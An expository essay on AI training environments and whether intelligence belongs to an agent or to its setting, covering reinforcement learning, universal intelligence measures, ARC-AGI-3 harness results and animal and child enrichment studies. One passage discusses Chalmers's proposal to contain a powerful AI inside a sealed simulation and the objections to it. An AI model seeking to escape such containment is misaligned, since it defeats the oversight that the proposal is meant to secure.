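# Artificial training environments and the dependence of intelligence on context

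## What is a training environment, and in what ways might intelligence depend on one?

A training environment is whatever an artificial learning system gets input from, and in some cases acts on, during training. For a program that learns Go, the environment is the board, the rules and an opponent. For a robot arm it may be a simulated table with blocks, and for a language model it is, at first, a very large collection of text. All of these are simpler than the world people grow up in. A child who learns to stack blocks also learns that a falling block can hurt, that a sibling may want a block back, and that play stops for supper. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a machine misses anything important by learning without such experiences.

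The British mathematician Alan Turing raised an early form of the question in 1950. He thought writing a program to simulate an adult mind would take too long, so he proposed writing one to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He attributed the adult mind to its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. In his plan, a programmer would supply the state at birth and a teacher would supply the education. The plan did not include the other experience, which takes up most of a child's waking life, and Turing did not comment on the omission.

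Turing knew that his "child machine" would have no legs and possibly no eyes. He thought this need not matter much, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, was educated once she and her teacher could communicate with each other. Rewards and punishments could do part of the teaching, but they carry so little information that the machine would also have to take instructions in some language. He was undecided whether to start with an abstract activity such as chess or to buy the machine the best sense organs available and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them, and he recommended trying both.

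### The loop of observation, action and reward

Teaching by reward and punishment is now called reinforcement learning. It is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to a higher score become more likely. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out the standard form in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. The agent is the part that receives observations and chooses actions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step t, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and chooses an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a numerical reward, Rₜ₊₁, and a new state, Sₜ₊₁. In the simplest case, a single function, p(s′, r | s, a), describes the environment completely. It gives the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s.

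DoorKey, a small maze in the MiniGrid package of simple grid worlds, is an example of the loop. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) uses a version in which a wall divides a square into two rooms. The agent and a key start on one side of the wall, and a goal square lies on the other. The agent must fetch the key and unlock a door in the wall to reach the goal, and it receives a reward only when it gets there. The positions of the wall, door, key, goal and agent all change from one attempt, or episode, to the next.

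At first the agent moves mostly at random, bumps into walls, and in most episodes runs out of time without a reward. Eventually, by chance, it does everything in the right order and steps onto the goal. A simple learning method then raises the agent's estimate of how valuable that last move was. In later episodes, moves that lead to the neighbouring square also gain value, and the credit spreads backwards through the door and eventually to the key. The agent learns to go for the key at once, although it never received a reward for touching one. The changing layout makes this harder, since a memorised route won't work in the next episode.

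The designer's choice of reward strongly affects what an agent learns. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot receives +1 for escaping a maze and zero at all other times, and it shows no improvement. A quick escape and a slow one earn the same total, so the robot has no incentive to hurry. A reward of −1 for every step before the escape fixes this. MiniGrid instead gives a smaller reward for a slower escape. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula as r = 1 − 0.9 × t/t_max, where t is the number of steps the agent took and t_max is the number it was allowed. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that escapes in 20 earns 0.82, one that takes 80 earns 0.28, and one that never escapes earns zero.

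A third fix is to discount future rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ⁻¹, where γ is a little below 1. The value of a square then depends on what tends to come after it. Sutton and Barto give the example of a five-by-five grid in which any move from a certain square, A, earns 10 points and takes the agent to a square on the bottom edge. An agent that moves at random often hits the boundary there and loses a point each time. With γ = 0.9, the square on the edge has a value of −1.3, so A has a value of 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward of 10.

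*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "environment" only for the possible states, the possible actions and the rules that lead from one state to the next. In this scheme, the reward, the starting point and the stopping condition make up the task. The same maze can therefore be used for several tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps.

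### What changes when the system only reads

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, has no such loop. The model receives a passage of text and assigns probabilities to the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actual next word more likely. If the passage runs "she put the key in the" and the model favours "drawer" where the writer had "lock", the adjustment makes "lock" more likely, but the rest of the passage stays the same. In the maze, a wrong turn changes where the agent is and what it encounters next.

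Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, call training on fixed data an open loop and training in an environment a closed one. They argue that a model trained in an open loop gets no feedback on how its output changes a situation, and so no practice in recovering from its own errors. They seem right about practice, but the argument is weaker when applied to knowledge, because text contains many accounts of other people's errors and their consequences.

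Many developers now pretrain a model on text and then train it further by reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience. In a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*, they say this experience will "dwarf the scale of human data". This is a forecast by two researchers who have spent their careers on reinforcement learning, and it leaves open what sort of environment the experience should come from.

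### The main kinds of environment

The simplest training environments are collections of text, such as books, web pages and program code, which a system can read but cannot affect. Games have fixed rules and a clear score, and range from old Atari titles to Go and StarCraft II. Physics simulators such as MuJoCo compute how bodies move under gravity and friction, so a simulated robot can fall repeatedly without breaking anything.

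Some training environments give a language model a working replica of a workplace or of software people use on the job. WebArena, for instance, is a set of fully functional websites. People use such replicas to test agents as well as to train them. A trained model can also generate the environment itself. In WebEvolver, a language model replaces the web server and predicts the next page from the current page and the agent's action.

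Code written in advance determines what happens next in a game or a replica website, while a neural network estimates it in a generated world. Li and colleagues see a trade-off between the two. Code is reliable, but someone has to write it, and it covers only the situations that person planned for. A neural network can produce new situations almost without limit, but there is less assurance that they are right.

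### Five parts of richness

Surveys mostly sort environments by formal properties. Luo and colleagues, who started from more than 2,000 papers, use seven headings, including the number of agents, how much of the state the agent can observe, and whether its actions are button presses, continuous movements or text. These headings help engineers choose an environment, but most indicate little about how much there is to learn in it, which is what people usually mean when they call an environment rich.

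Richness in this sense has five parts: variety of worlds, complexity of rules, sensory detail, other agents, and lasting consequences. The two-room maze can gain any one of them without the rest. Thousands of different floor plans would add variety. Doors that open only in a certain order would make the rules more complex. Photographic images in place of coded squares would add sensory detail without changing the task. A second agent seeking the same key would add competition, and possibly bargaining. Lasting consequences would require removing the reset, so that a lost key stayed lost.

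Go and a household differ on nearly every count.

| | Go | A household |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of worlds | One board and one set of rules | No two homes alike, and each changes from day to day |
| Complexity of rules | A few rules with enormously complicated results | Physical and social rules, many of which nobody has written down |
| Sensory detail | 361 points, each black, white or empty | Sight, sound, touch, smell |
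| Other agents | One opponent, with directly opposed aims | Several people whose aims partly agree |
| Lasting consequences | Within a single game only | A broken cup stays broken, and people remember a broken promise |

Go is therefore very rich in one respect but poor in most others. The player also sees the whole state of the game, whereas most of what matters in a household is hidden behind doors or in people's minds.

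Counting the possible states of an environment does not measure any of this well. In *DeepMind Lab2D*, which describes a tool for building grid worlds, Beattie, Köppe and colleagues (2020) point out that tic-tac-toe generates only trivial complexity while Go generates a great deal, and they argue that size alone does not explain the difference. If the walls of the maze could be painted any of a million colours, the environment would have a million times as many states, but an agent could ignore the paint and do just as well.

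The same researchers built Running With Scissors, a visually simple game with complex interaction between players. Two players move around a grid of 16 by 24 squares, each seeing only a five-by-five window, and collect tokens for rock, paper or scissors. When one player fires a beam at the other, the tokens they hold decide the score by the usual rules. In the playground version, a player just picks a move. Here, each player has to carry out the choice over time, in partial view of an opponent who can scout, take countermeasures or feint. Beattie and colleagues conclude that two-dimensional worlds lose "very little, if any" expressiveness compared with three-dimensional ones. That is plausible for strategy and social behaviour, but less so for physical tasks such as folding a shirt. They were also introducing a two-dimensional tool, which may have inclined them towards this conclusion.

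Designers most often leave out lasting consequences. In an episodic task, as Sutton and Barto define it, each episode begins independently of how the previous one ended. This makes the mathematics easier, but it means that the consequences of a mistake end with the episode. Silver and Sutton want agents to have long, continuous streams of experience instead. Li and colleagues report that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, while the study of its diversity, complexity and fidelity is less developed. For now, calling one environment richer than another is largely a matter of judgement.

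### Four claims about dependence

Someone who holds that intelligence depends on its surroundings may mean any of the following:

- The production claim: it takes rich surroundings to produce an intelligent system.
- The location claim: intelligence exists only in an agent together with its setting.
- The meaning claim: context fixes what words and actions mean.
- The transfer claim: what a system learns in a simulation may not fit the real world.

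A person can accept any one of these four claims and reject the other three. People often conflate them, perhaps because each can be used to cast doubt on a machine that has learned from text or games.

Someone who accepts only the production claim thinks that a mind needs a varied childhood to become intelligent, but that it then stays intelligent anywhere, even in an empty cell, as a fired pot stays hard once it leaves the kiln. On this view, a mind's intelligence is its own. The same person can believe that words have fixed meanings which a dictionary records, and that a detailed enough simulation would serve as the childhood, with nothing lost when the mind leaves it.

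The location claim treats intelligence more like the fit of a key. A key is neither good nor bad until there is a lock for it, but a locksmith can cut one from a pattern in a minute. Similarly, intelligence depends on a setting but doesn't require a long history in a complex one. Someone who holds this view can call a hand-written program intelligent in the one simple setting it was written for, and needs no theory of how words get their meanings. They have some reason to worry about whether intelligence transfers to a new setting, but not if a simulation has the same structure as the real setting. Sutton and Barto's framework gives this view some support, though they do not argue for it. They count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and a person's muscles, and they let the boundary between agent and environment vary with the purpose.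 This raises the question of what an intelligence score measures, and any formal measure of intelligence depends on some answer to it.

The claim that an action's meaning depends on context can be accepted without the other claims about how intelligence depends on its environment. Even in tic-tac-toe, a very simple environment, a cross in the corner may be a threat, a block or a blunder, depending on the other marks. A person can accept that a raised hand is a vote in one room and a question in another, and still think that a machine could learn the difference from modest training material, keep the resulting intelligence inside itself and use it anywhere.

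Suppose a robot learned to grasp in a simulator where the friction was slightly wrong, and it now drops real cups. Its engineer may accept only the transfer claim. She can attribute the failure to one incorrect number without objecting to the simulator as a place for intelligence to form. This kind of failure is also not closely related to how rich the environment is. A Go program can move from practice games to a tournament without loss because the rules are the same, while a robot trained in a detailed simulated kitchen with the wrong friction will drop things.

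Different evidence also bears on each claim. The dropped cup supports the transfer claim but not the production claim. If agents trained on many mazes beat agents trained on one, in mazes new to both, that would support the production claim, but only about variety. Experiments are less useful for testing the location claim, because two people can agree on every score an agent would earn in every possible setting and still disagree about whether those scores describe the agent or the agent and its setting together.

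## Does intelligence belong to the agent, or to the agent in its setting?

On the location claim, an agent is intelligent only together with its setting. The best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence seems to rule this out, because it gives every agent a single score to take wherever it goes. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions by psychologists and other experts and boiled them down to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this as a sum over all environments μ in a set E:

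Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, supplies both observations and rewards, so it includes the task. E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate, including the probabilities of chance events. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and Legg and Hutter include only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1.

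K(μ) measures how complicated an environment μ is by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the reference machine. The weight of each environment is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this measure. Its V is high for chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it gains a little reward in almost every environment.

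The weights favour simple worlds because Legg and Hutter think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. An intelligence test marks 10 as the correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8, although a polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They also want to separate intelligence from luck. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying "Yes" wins the note and saying "No" loses it, but a "Yes" in the thirteenth round gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "No" in that round and live, but a player who spotted it and said "Yes" would still have made the better choice.

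Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and said that this was not straightforward. A deeper difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power.

### How the choice of weights changes the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a guessing game adapted from Legg and Hutter. In the game, a player predicts how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Each coin lands heads nine times in ten, so a guess of "two" is right about 80% of the time and a guess of "one" about 20%. An agent called Mapper earns 0.9 in the maze, but it always guesses "one" in the game and earns 0.2. Another agent, Counter, keeps track of the tosses and earns 0.8 in the game, but only 0.3 in the maze.

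One reference machine might have a built-in instruction for random draws, so that the coin game takes 2 bits to describe and the maze takes 3. Another might have a built-in instruction for drawing grids, so that the coin game takes 3 bits and the maze takes 2.

| | Weight of maze | Weight of coin game | Mapper's score | Counter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
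| Second machine | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

On the first machine, Mapper scores 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.2, or about 0.16. Counter is the more intelligent agent on that machine, but Mapper is more intelligent on the second. Neither agent has changed, and each still earns the same in each environment. Real descriptions would be much longer, and the real sum has infinitely many terms, but the reversal works the same way.

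Legg and Hutter knew that K depends on the machine, but they called it nearly independent of the choice because any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of the translator to K, and for reasonable machines the translator is short. This argument works well for predicting a long sequence, where a poor choice of machine adds only a fixed number of errors. It is less reassuring here because K is an exponent in the weights, so a translator of only 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

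Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the weights given to different environments. They describe an environment with two buttons, where pressing one first leads to full reward forever ("heaven") and pressing the other first leads to none ("hell"). They give this environment a weight of 0.999 and let all the others share the remaining 0.001. Any agent that presses the heaven button first then scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001.

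A particular agent will score poorly if the weights favor environments in which its first action leads to the lowest possible reward from then on. This is true even of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which by construction has the highest possible score under the original weights. Conversely, any policy that a computer can carry out, even "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

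Leike and Hutter show that an intelligent agent may fail to correct a bad starting assumption. They choose AIXI's starting weights to strongly favor a world that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed routine, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure from it. As long as AIXI follows the routine, its observations fit this world and a harmless one equally well. It never tries the one action that would tell them apart, unless the routine gives so little reward that AIXI has almost nothing to lose.

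Leike and Hutter call the machines in these proofs unnatural, but a defender of universal intelligence who wanted to exclude them would need a test for natural machines, and nobody has found one. Requiring a short translator to and from some agreed machine would help, but someone would still have to choose that machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It welcomes the link between intelligence and performance across many environments, but rejects simplicity as a reason for the weights given to those environments.

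Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one, so this test cannot replace weights as a way of ranking agents. For any two agents that behave differently in a way that matters, one computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second, and another does the opposite. A full list of an agent's rewards in each environment may therefore describe the agent alone, but any ranking of agents across all computable environments also depends on a judgement about which environments matter.

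### Chollet and Yudkowsky on general intelligence

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. His 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* argues against the idea that an AI could repeatedly redesign itself and soon far surpass humanity. He wrote that intelligence is situational, and that a brain works as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture full of tools. He doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus at the bottom of the sea would last more than a few days. He also noted that most people with extremely high IQs lead ordinary lives, and took this as a sign that circumstances limit what a brain can do.

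Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. For instance, if every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, every rule for predicting the next toss is right half the time. He concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only intelligence specialised for certain problems.

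Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the main proponents of the idea Chollet was attacking, replied within weeks. He argued that the theorem applies to a universe without order, and ours is highly ordered. A mind that is good at finding this order can use it on many different problems, including ones its ancestors never met. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have walked on the moon, although the moon was not part of the setting in which either species evolved. Legg and Hutter had answered the same objection more briefly ten years earlier, by pointing out that their measure does not weight all environments equally.

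Yudkowsky seems right about the theorem. The argument from high IQs is also weak, because it concerns achievement rather than intelligence. A gifted person who spends her life in a dull job has had fewer opportunities but is no less intelligent, just as the clever player with the $10 notes was not stupid to say "Yes". But Yudkowsky's reply still ties intelligence to a setting, though a very large one, a universe with this kind of order. How much that concedes depends on how narrow one thinks the relevant setting is. One can leave the setting out of the description if it is the whole physical universe, which every agent anyone ever builds will share, but not if it is a particular body and culture, as Chollet thought.

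In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. In simplified form, he divides how far a system has to generalise by the sum of its priors (what its makers built in) and its experience. Skill alone counts for little, because developers can increase it with more training data or more built-in knowledge. If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge, and one reaches a given standard at chess after 100 games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, although they play equally well.

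Chollet restricts the range of tasks to those that matter to humans and does not claim the result is universal. This avoids much of the difficulty with weights, but it means admitting that somebody has chosen them. Once the range is fixed, his definition does allow efficiency to be a property of the system itself.

### Barack and Jaegle's argument for extended intelligence

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and argue that no agent is intelligent by itself. They start from the premise that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks. A disposition is a potential that something has even when it is not showing it. A student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen, and she is still good at it when asleep. If something has a disposition, then some statement of the form "if this happened, it would respond in that way" is true of it as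 it actually is.

The next step is to find out what has the disposition. Barack and Jaegle give the example of a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket that, when connected correctly, light any working bulb screwed into the socket. The battery can produce a current, the wire can conduct it, and the socket can pass it to a bulb, but no one or two of these parts can light a bulb without the rest. The disposition to light bulbs therefore belongs to the whole system.

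Barack and Jaegle turn this into a test. Philosophers use the word "fink" for something that stops a disposition from showing when it should, such as a device that short-circuits a wire whenever someone connects a battery. Barack and Jaegle argue that nothing can be its own fink. A thing fails their test if, as it actually stands, it doesn't respond to the right stimulus, and the battery on its own fails. When a thing fails, either it never had the disposition or someone has drawn its boundary in the wrong place.

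Barack and Jaegle argue that the ability to navigate belongs to an agent together with its surroundings. They imagine three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto has to get from his hotel to the Metropolitan Museum in Manhattan. He takes many wrong turns but eventually arrives, because the regular street grid limits the ways he can go wrong. Notto carries a notebook of directions and gets there much faster. Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods and can only wander at random. The three differ in what surrounds them, so Barack and Jaegle conclude that what can navigate is Otto-in-Manhattan, or Notto with his notebook in Manhattan, rather than either man alone.

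They draw three conclusions from this. Intelligence is context-bound, because an agent moved out of the setting it has adapted to may lose most of its abilities. It is task-particular, because a change of setting often changes the task. For example, a mathematics exam with a calculator requires different skills from one without. Intelligence is also incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for comparing agents in different settings. To show how much depends on context, they compare Fred, a master maker of stone axes, with George, who lives in the year 3000 and pushes buttons in an automated tool factory. George makes far better tools with far less effort and would beat Fred in any modern aptitude test, but Fred would win any test of the skills that mattered in his own time.

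On this view, artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible. Barack and Jaegle reinterpret benchmarks, and even Legg and Hutter's formula, rather than dismiss them. They treat doing well on a weighted sum over infinitely many environments as one more particular task. If they are right about this, we would expect the reversal between Mapper and Counter.

### The objection from the fragile glass

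A glass breaks only when something strikes it, but people attribute fragility to the glass, not to the glass and the hammer together. The glass is fragile even in a cupboard, or when packed in padding so that a blow would not break it. By the same reasoning, Wotto in the woods still has whatever Otto has, because he too would blunder his way to the museum if he were taken to Manhattan. The street grid, like the hammer, seems to be a condition under which the disposition shows itself rather than a part of what has it.

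Barack and Jaegle call this problem profound. Their example is a plant, which needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen even though carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. They propose excluding from the intelligent system anything that an agent needs for all kinds of tasks. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis and do sums, so oxygen is not part of the system. The street grid is part of the system because it is specific to navigation.

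This rule does not work well on their own example. Without carbon dioxide, a plant can still bend towards the light for a time, but it cannot make oxygen. Carbon dioxide is therefore specific to one of the things the plant does, and the rule would seem to count it as part of the oxygen-making system, which is the result they wanted to avoid. The agent itself is present in all its tasks, so the rule would exclude the agent too if they did not make an exception for it. They claim only that the fink test and this rule capture the central cases, not that the two are together necessary or sufficient.

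Still, some dispositions do depend on surroundings. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that a key's power to open a certain door is one of them, since a locksmith can take that power away by changing the lock without touching the key. Fragility doesn't depend on surroundings in this way, because an exact copy of a fragile glass is fragile anywhere.

Human and machine abilities seem to include both kinds. The ability to find the museum is like the key, because a new street plan would destroy it. The ability to learn a street plan is more like the glass, because the person can take it to the next city. This suggests that Barack and Jaegle are right about many particular skills, but their argument is much weaker against a definition like Chollet's, which is about learning. Even learning depends on some fit with the world, as AIXI's failure under bad weights shows, but the fit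 can be much looser.

### Could a mind develop inside a virtual world?

The philosopher David Chalmers raised a practical version of this question in a 2010 paper on the singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion. He suggested that people could keep a powerful AI from doing harm by developing it inside a simulated world and studying it from outside. Ideally, no information about our world would get in. He conceded that some information would have to get out of the simulation, since there is no point in making an AI that nobody can observe.

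Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, argued against this idea in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). In his view, intelligence comes from a constant and very detailed exchange between senses, muscles and the outside world, and a closed system would never acquire it. He expected superhuman intelligence to appear only as a distributed network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain.

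Chalmers answered in a reply to his critics the same year. He had some sympathy with the general outlook, since he and Andy Clark had argued in a 1998 paper that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. (Barack and Jaegle adapted Otto from that paper.) But he did not think this outlook counted against his proposal, because an AI in a virtual world could have a virtual body and virtual surroundings to interact with. If interaction is what matters, Heylighen would have to show that simulated interaction cannot be rich enough. Whether such an AI's words would refer to anything outside its simulation is a separate problem.

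Heylighen's first prediction has failed, at least in its strong form. Developers have trained language models largely on text, with no body and no stream of sensations like an animal's, and these models can do a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. Heylighen's second prediction is harder to judge. A single model now does better than most people on some tests, but it learned from the writing of very many people, and others build its tools and check its work, so the whole arrangement is not so far from a Global Brain.

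These models do not vindicate Chalmers's proposal either. He wanted a world into which no information about ours could leak, but the human text used to train these models consists almost entirely of such information. The people who wrote it had already cooked, measured, built and quarrelled. Much of the interaction that Heylighen thought necessary did take place, but people did it and the model received their record of it. Heylighen's point that the machine's knowledge came from people acting in the world therefore still holds.

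A model's dependence on the people who wrote its training text shows more about how an intelligent system comes to be than about where its intelligence is. An heir has her money even though she did not earn it. Similarly, a developer can copy a trained model to another computer and run it there without the people who wrote its training text. The dependence does continue in one respect, because the world changes and a model's knowledge goes out of date unless someone supplies new text or the model can look things up.

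### One model, two scores

The tests on Astra also provide an example for the dispute about where intelligence is located. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Its aim follows his 2019 definition, and ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. People can solve all of the games. Astra scored 62.7% in one set of tests and 99.9% in another. The main difference between the two sets was the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory and tools and passes its actions on.

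With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep as it plays. With the Provider Adapter, the model also keeps its internal reasoning between requests, and the software condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available. The two headline figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is just as clear at the same setting. At "high", Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, and the Provider Adapter run cost less than half as much.

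For Barack and Jaegle, the adapter would play the role of Notto's notebook. The model stayed the same in both cases while the system that played the games changed, so the score must describe the system. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives even more of the credit to things outside the model, at least in its headline.

Someone who thinks that intelligence belongs to the agent can compare the Standard harness to the fluff around the glass. The adapter lets Astra keep its own reasoning but does not tell it how to play. Taking that reasoning away is like making a chess player forget her plan after every move. On this view, 99.9% is closer to what Astra can do, and 62.7% measures how well it plays with a handicap.

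An earlier case suggests that a weaker model does not come close to a perfect score with similar help, though it should if the harness accounted for most of the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI ran its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with retained reasoning and condensed context.

| | ARC Prize's usual harness | Retained reasoning and condensed context |
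|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The table is only a rough comparison, because OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself and the conditions may not match exactly. Astra still did better with the worse harness than Sol did with the better one, so Constantin's headline understates how much the model matters.

The same episode contains a real-life version of Mapper and Counter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, so Sol was far behind it with one harness and ahead of it with the other. Chollet responded with a rule that allows general settings available to every customer but bans harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. According to The Decoder, he accepted that this could make comparisons between companies uneven, provided they state the settings and the cost.

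The rule in effect sets the boundary between the agent and its setting. This boundary seems sensible, because a general-purpose memory falls inside the agent and hints about the test are outside help. But it is still a choice someone made, and Sutton and Barto had already said that the boundary depends on one's purpose. A customer who will always use Astra with the adapter has good reason to treat the two as a single agent, while an engineer who wants to know what to improve has reason to separate them.

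We can't tell from either score how Astra would do in settings unlike these games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the model is probably a real advance, but says the key question is how robust its new abilities are. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. If those problems turn up, the 99.9% will apply only to Astra with its adapter in a certain kind of game. Barack and Jaegle would have described the score that way from the start.

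## What does the growth of natural intelligence show about the surroundings it needs?

Animals and people are a natural source of evidence on the production claim, which says that producing an intelligent system takes rich surroundings. Surroundings have shaped their intelligence on two timescales. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection produced a detailed plan for how the brain grows. Within a lifetime, experience shapes a brain that already has this plan. An artificial network usually starts from random settings, so its training may have to provide some of what evolution gives a brain, as well as what the brain gains from childhood experience.

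### Rats in lively and dull cages

In 1947 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb reported that rats he had kept at home as pets did better on problem-solving tests than rats from laboratory cages. *Enriched and Deprived Sensory Experience Induces Structural Changes and Rewires Connectivity* traces the systematic study of such effects to this observation. Mark Rosenzweig, Edward Bennett, Marian Diamond and David Krech took up that study at Berkeley around 1960. They had been training rats on problems, which was slow and expensive, so they decided to vary the rats' housing instead and let them learn on their own.

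*Social Ecology of Children's Vulnerability to Environmental Pollutants* describes experiments in which ten to twelve rats shared a large cage with ladders, wheels and blocks. The researchers kept changing the toys so that there was always something new. Other rats lived three to an ordinary laboratory cage, and in some experiments a third group each lived alone with nothing to explore.

The rats from the lively cages developed a heavier and thicker cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The difference in weight was only a few per cent, but it was consistent. Macmillan's *Experience affects brain development* reports that in 14 of 16 repetitions these rats had relatively more cortex than rats in poor housing. Bennett, Diamond and Krech (1964), in *Chemical and anatomical plasticity of brain*, ruled out handling by staff and extra running about as the main causes. They claimed only that the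 brain responds to pressure from its environment. A rat with a heavier cortex is not necessarily cleverer, although Hebb's pets suggest that the two may go together.

Bennett and colleagues already saw the changes in adult rats, and later experiments produced them at almost any age. The studies therefore don't show that stimulation must come early in life, although people often cite them as evidence that it must. Two hours a day in the lively cage, for 30 to 54 days, had similar effects to living there all the time. According to *The role of enriched environment in neural development and repair*, 30 days in the cage affected the thickness of the cortex more broadly than longer stays did, perhaps because the cage stopped being new.

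The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. If a rat with toys has more cortex than a rat in solitary confinement, the toys may have helped or the confinement may have done harm. Diamond, Rosenzweig and Bennett (1972), in *Effects of environmental enrichment and impoverishment on rat cerebral cortex*, tried to separate the two effects by comparing both groups with rats from the standard colony. But the standard cage is also very dull for a rat. *Enriched Environment Exposure Enhances Social Interactions and Oxytocin Responsiveness* points out that the "enriched" cage may be closer to a rat's natural surroundings. The experiments may therefore show what a rat loses in a bare box, but little about what it would gain from surroundings richer than its natural ones.

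### Is it enough to watch?

*Enriched Environment Induces Sex-Specific Changes in the Adult Neurogenesis* describes a 1975 experiment in which rats in standard housing could watch other rats in a cage with ladders and wheels but could not use the equipment themselves. The brains of the watching rats did not change.

Richard Held and Alan Hein tested the same idea more strictly with kittens in 1963. They used ten pairs and kept most of them in darkness except for three hours a day in a drum with striped walls. One kitten of each pair walked around the drum in a harness attached to a pivoting bar. The other sat in a gondola at the opposite end of the bar, so it moved whenever the first kitten did and saw much the same stripes go by.

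The walkers put out their paws when the researchers lowered them towards a table. They also avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a drop visible under one half. The passengers did not put out their paws, and they stepped onto the deep side about as often as the shallow one. Since the walkers and passengers had seen nearly the same things, the difference seemed to come from whether a kitten's own movements had changed what it saw.

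This is the animal version of the contrast between a system that acts in a maze and one that only reads, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The passengers caught up after two days of moving freely in a lit room, so riding had done them little lasting harm. They may also have stopped paying attention to stripes that were unrelated to anything they did. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens could learn to avoid the drop without walking around if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars. Acting on the world seems to be a good way to learn what sights mean, but perhaps not the only way.

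### Children in institutions and schools

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2000, is a rare randomised trial of children's surroundings. The researchers enrolled 136 children aged six to 31 months from Romanian institutions, where a few staff looked after many children and had little time to talk or play with any of them. They randomly assigned half to foster families, whom the project trained and paid, while the other half continued to receive the usual care.

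At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of 81, against 73 for the children under the usual care and 109 for local children who had never lived in an institution. The foster children who had moved earlier generally did better:

| Age on joining a foster family | Average score at 3½ years | Average score at 4½ years |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 94 | 85 |
| 18 to 24 months | 89 | 87 |
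| 24 to 30 months | 80 | 78 |
| Over 30 months | 80 | 72 |

The lottery decided which children got a family but not how old they were at the time, and each row represents only about 17 children. The results therefore don't prove that there is a critical period ending at about two, although many readers took them as proof. In later follow-ups, the effect of age was less clear, but the benefit of having a family lasted. At 18, those assigned to foster families by the lottery still scored about nine points higher than the rest.

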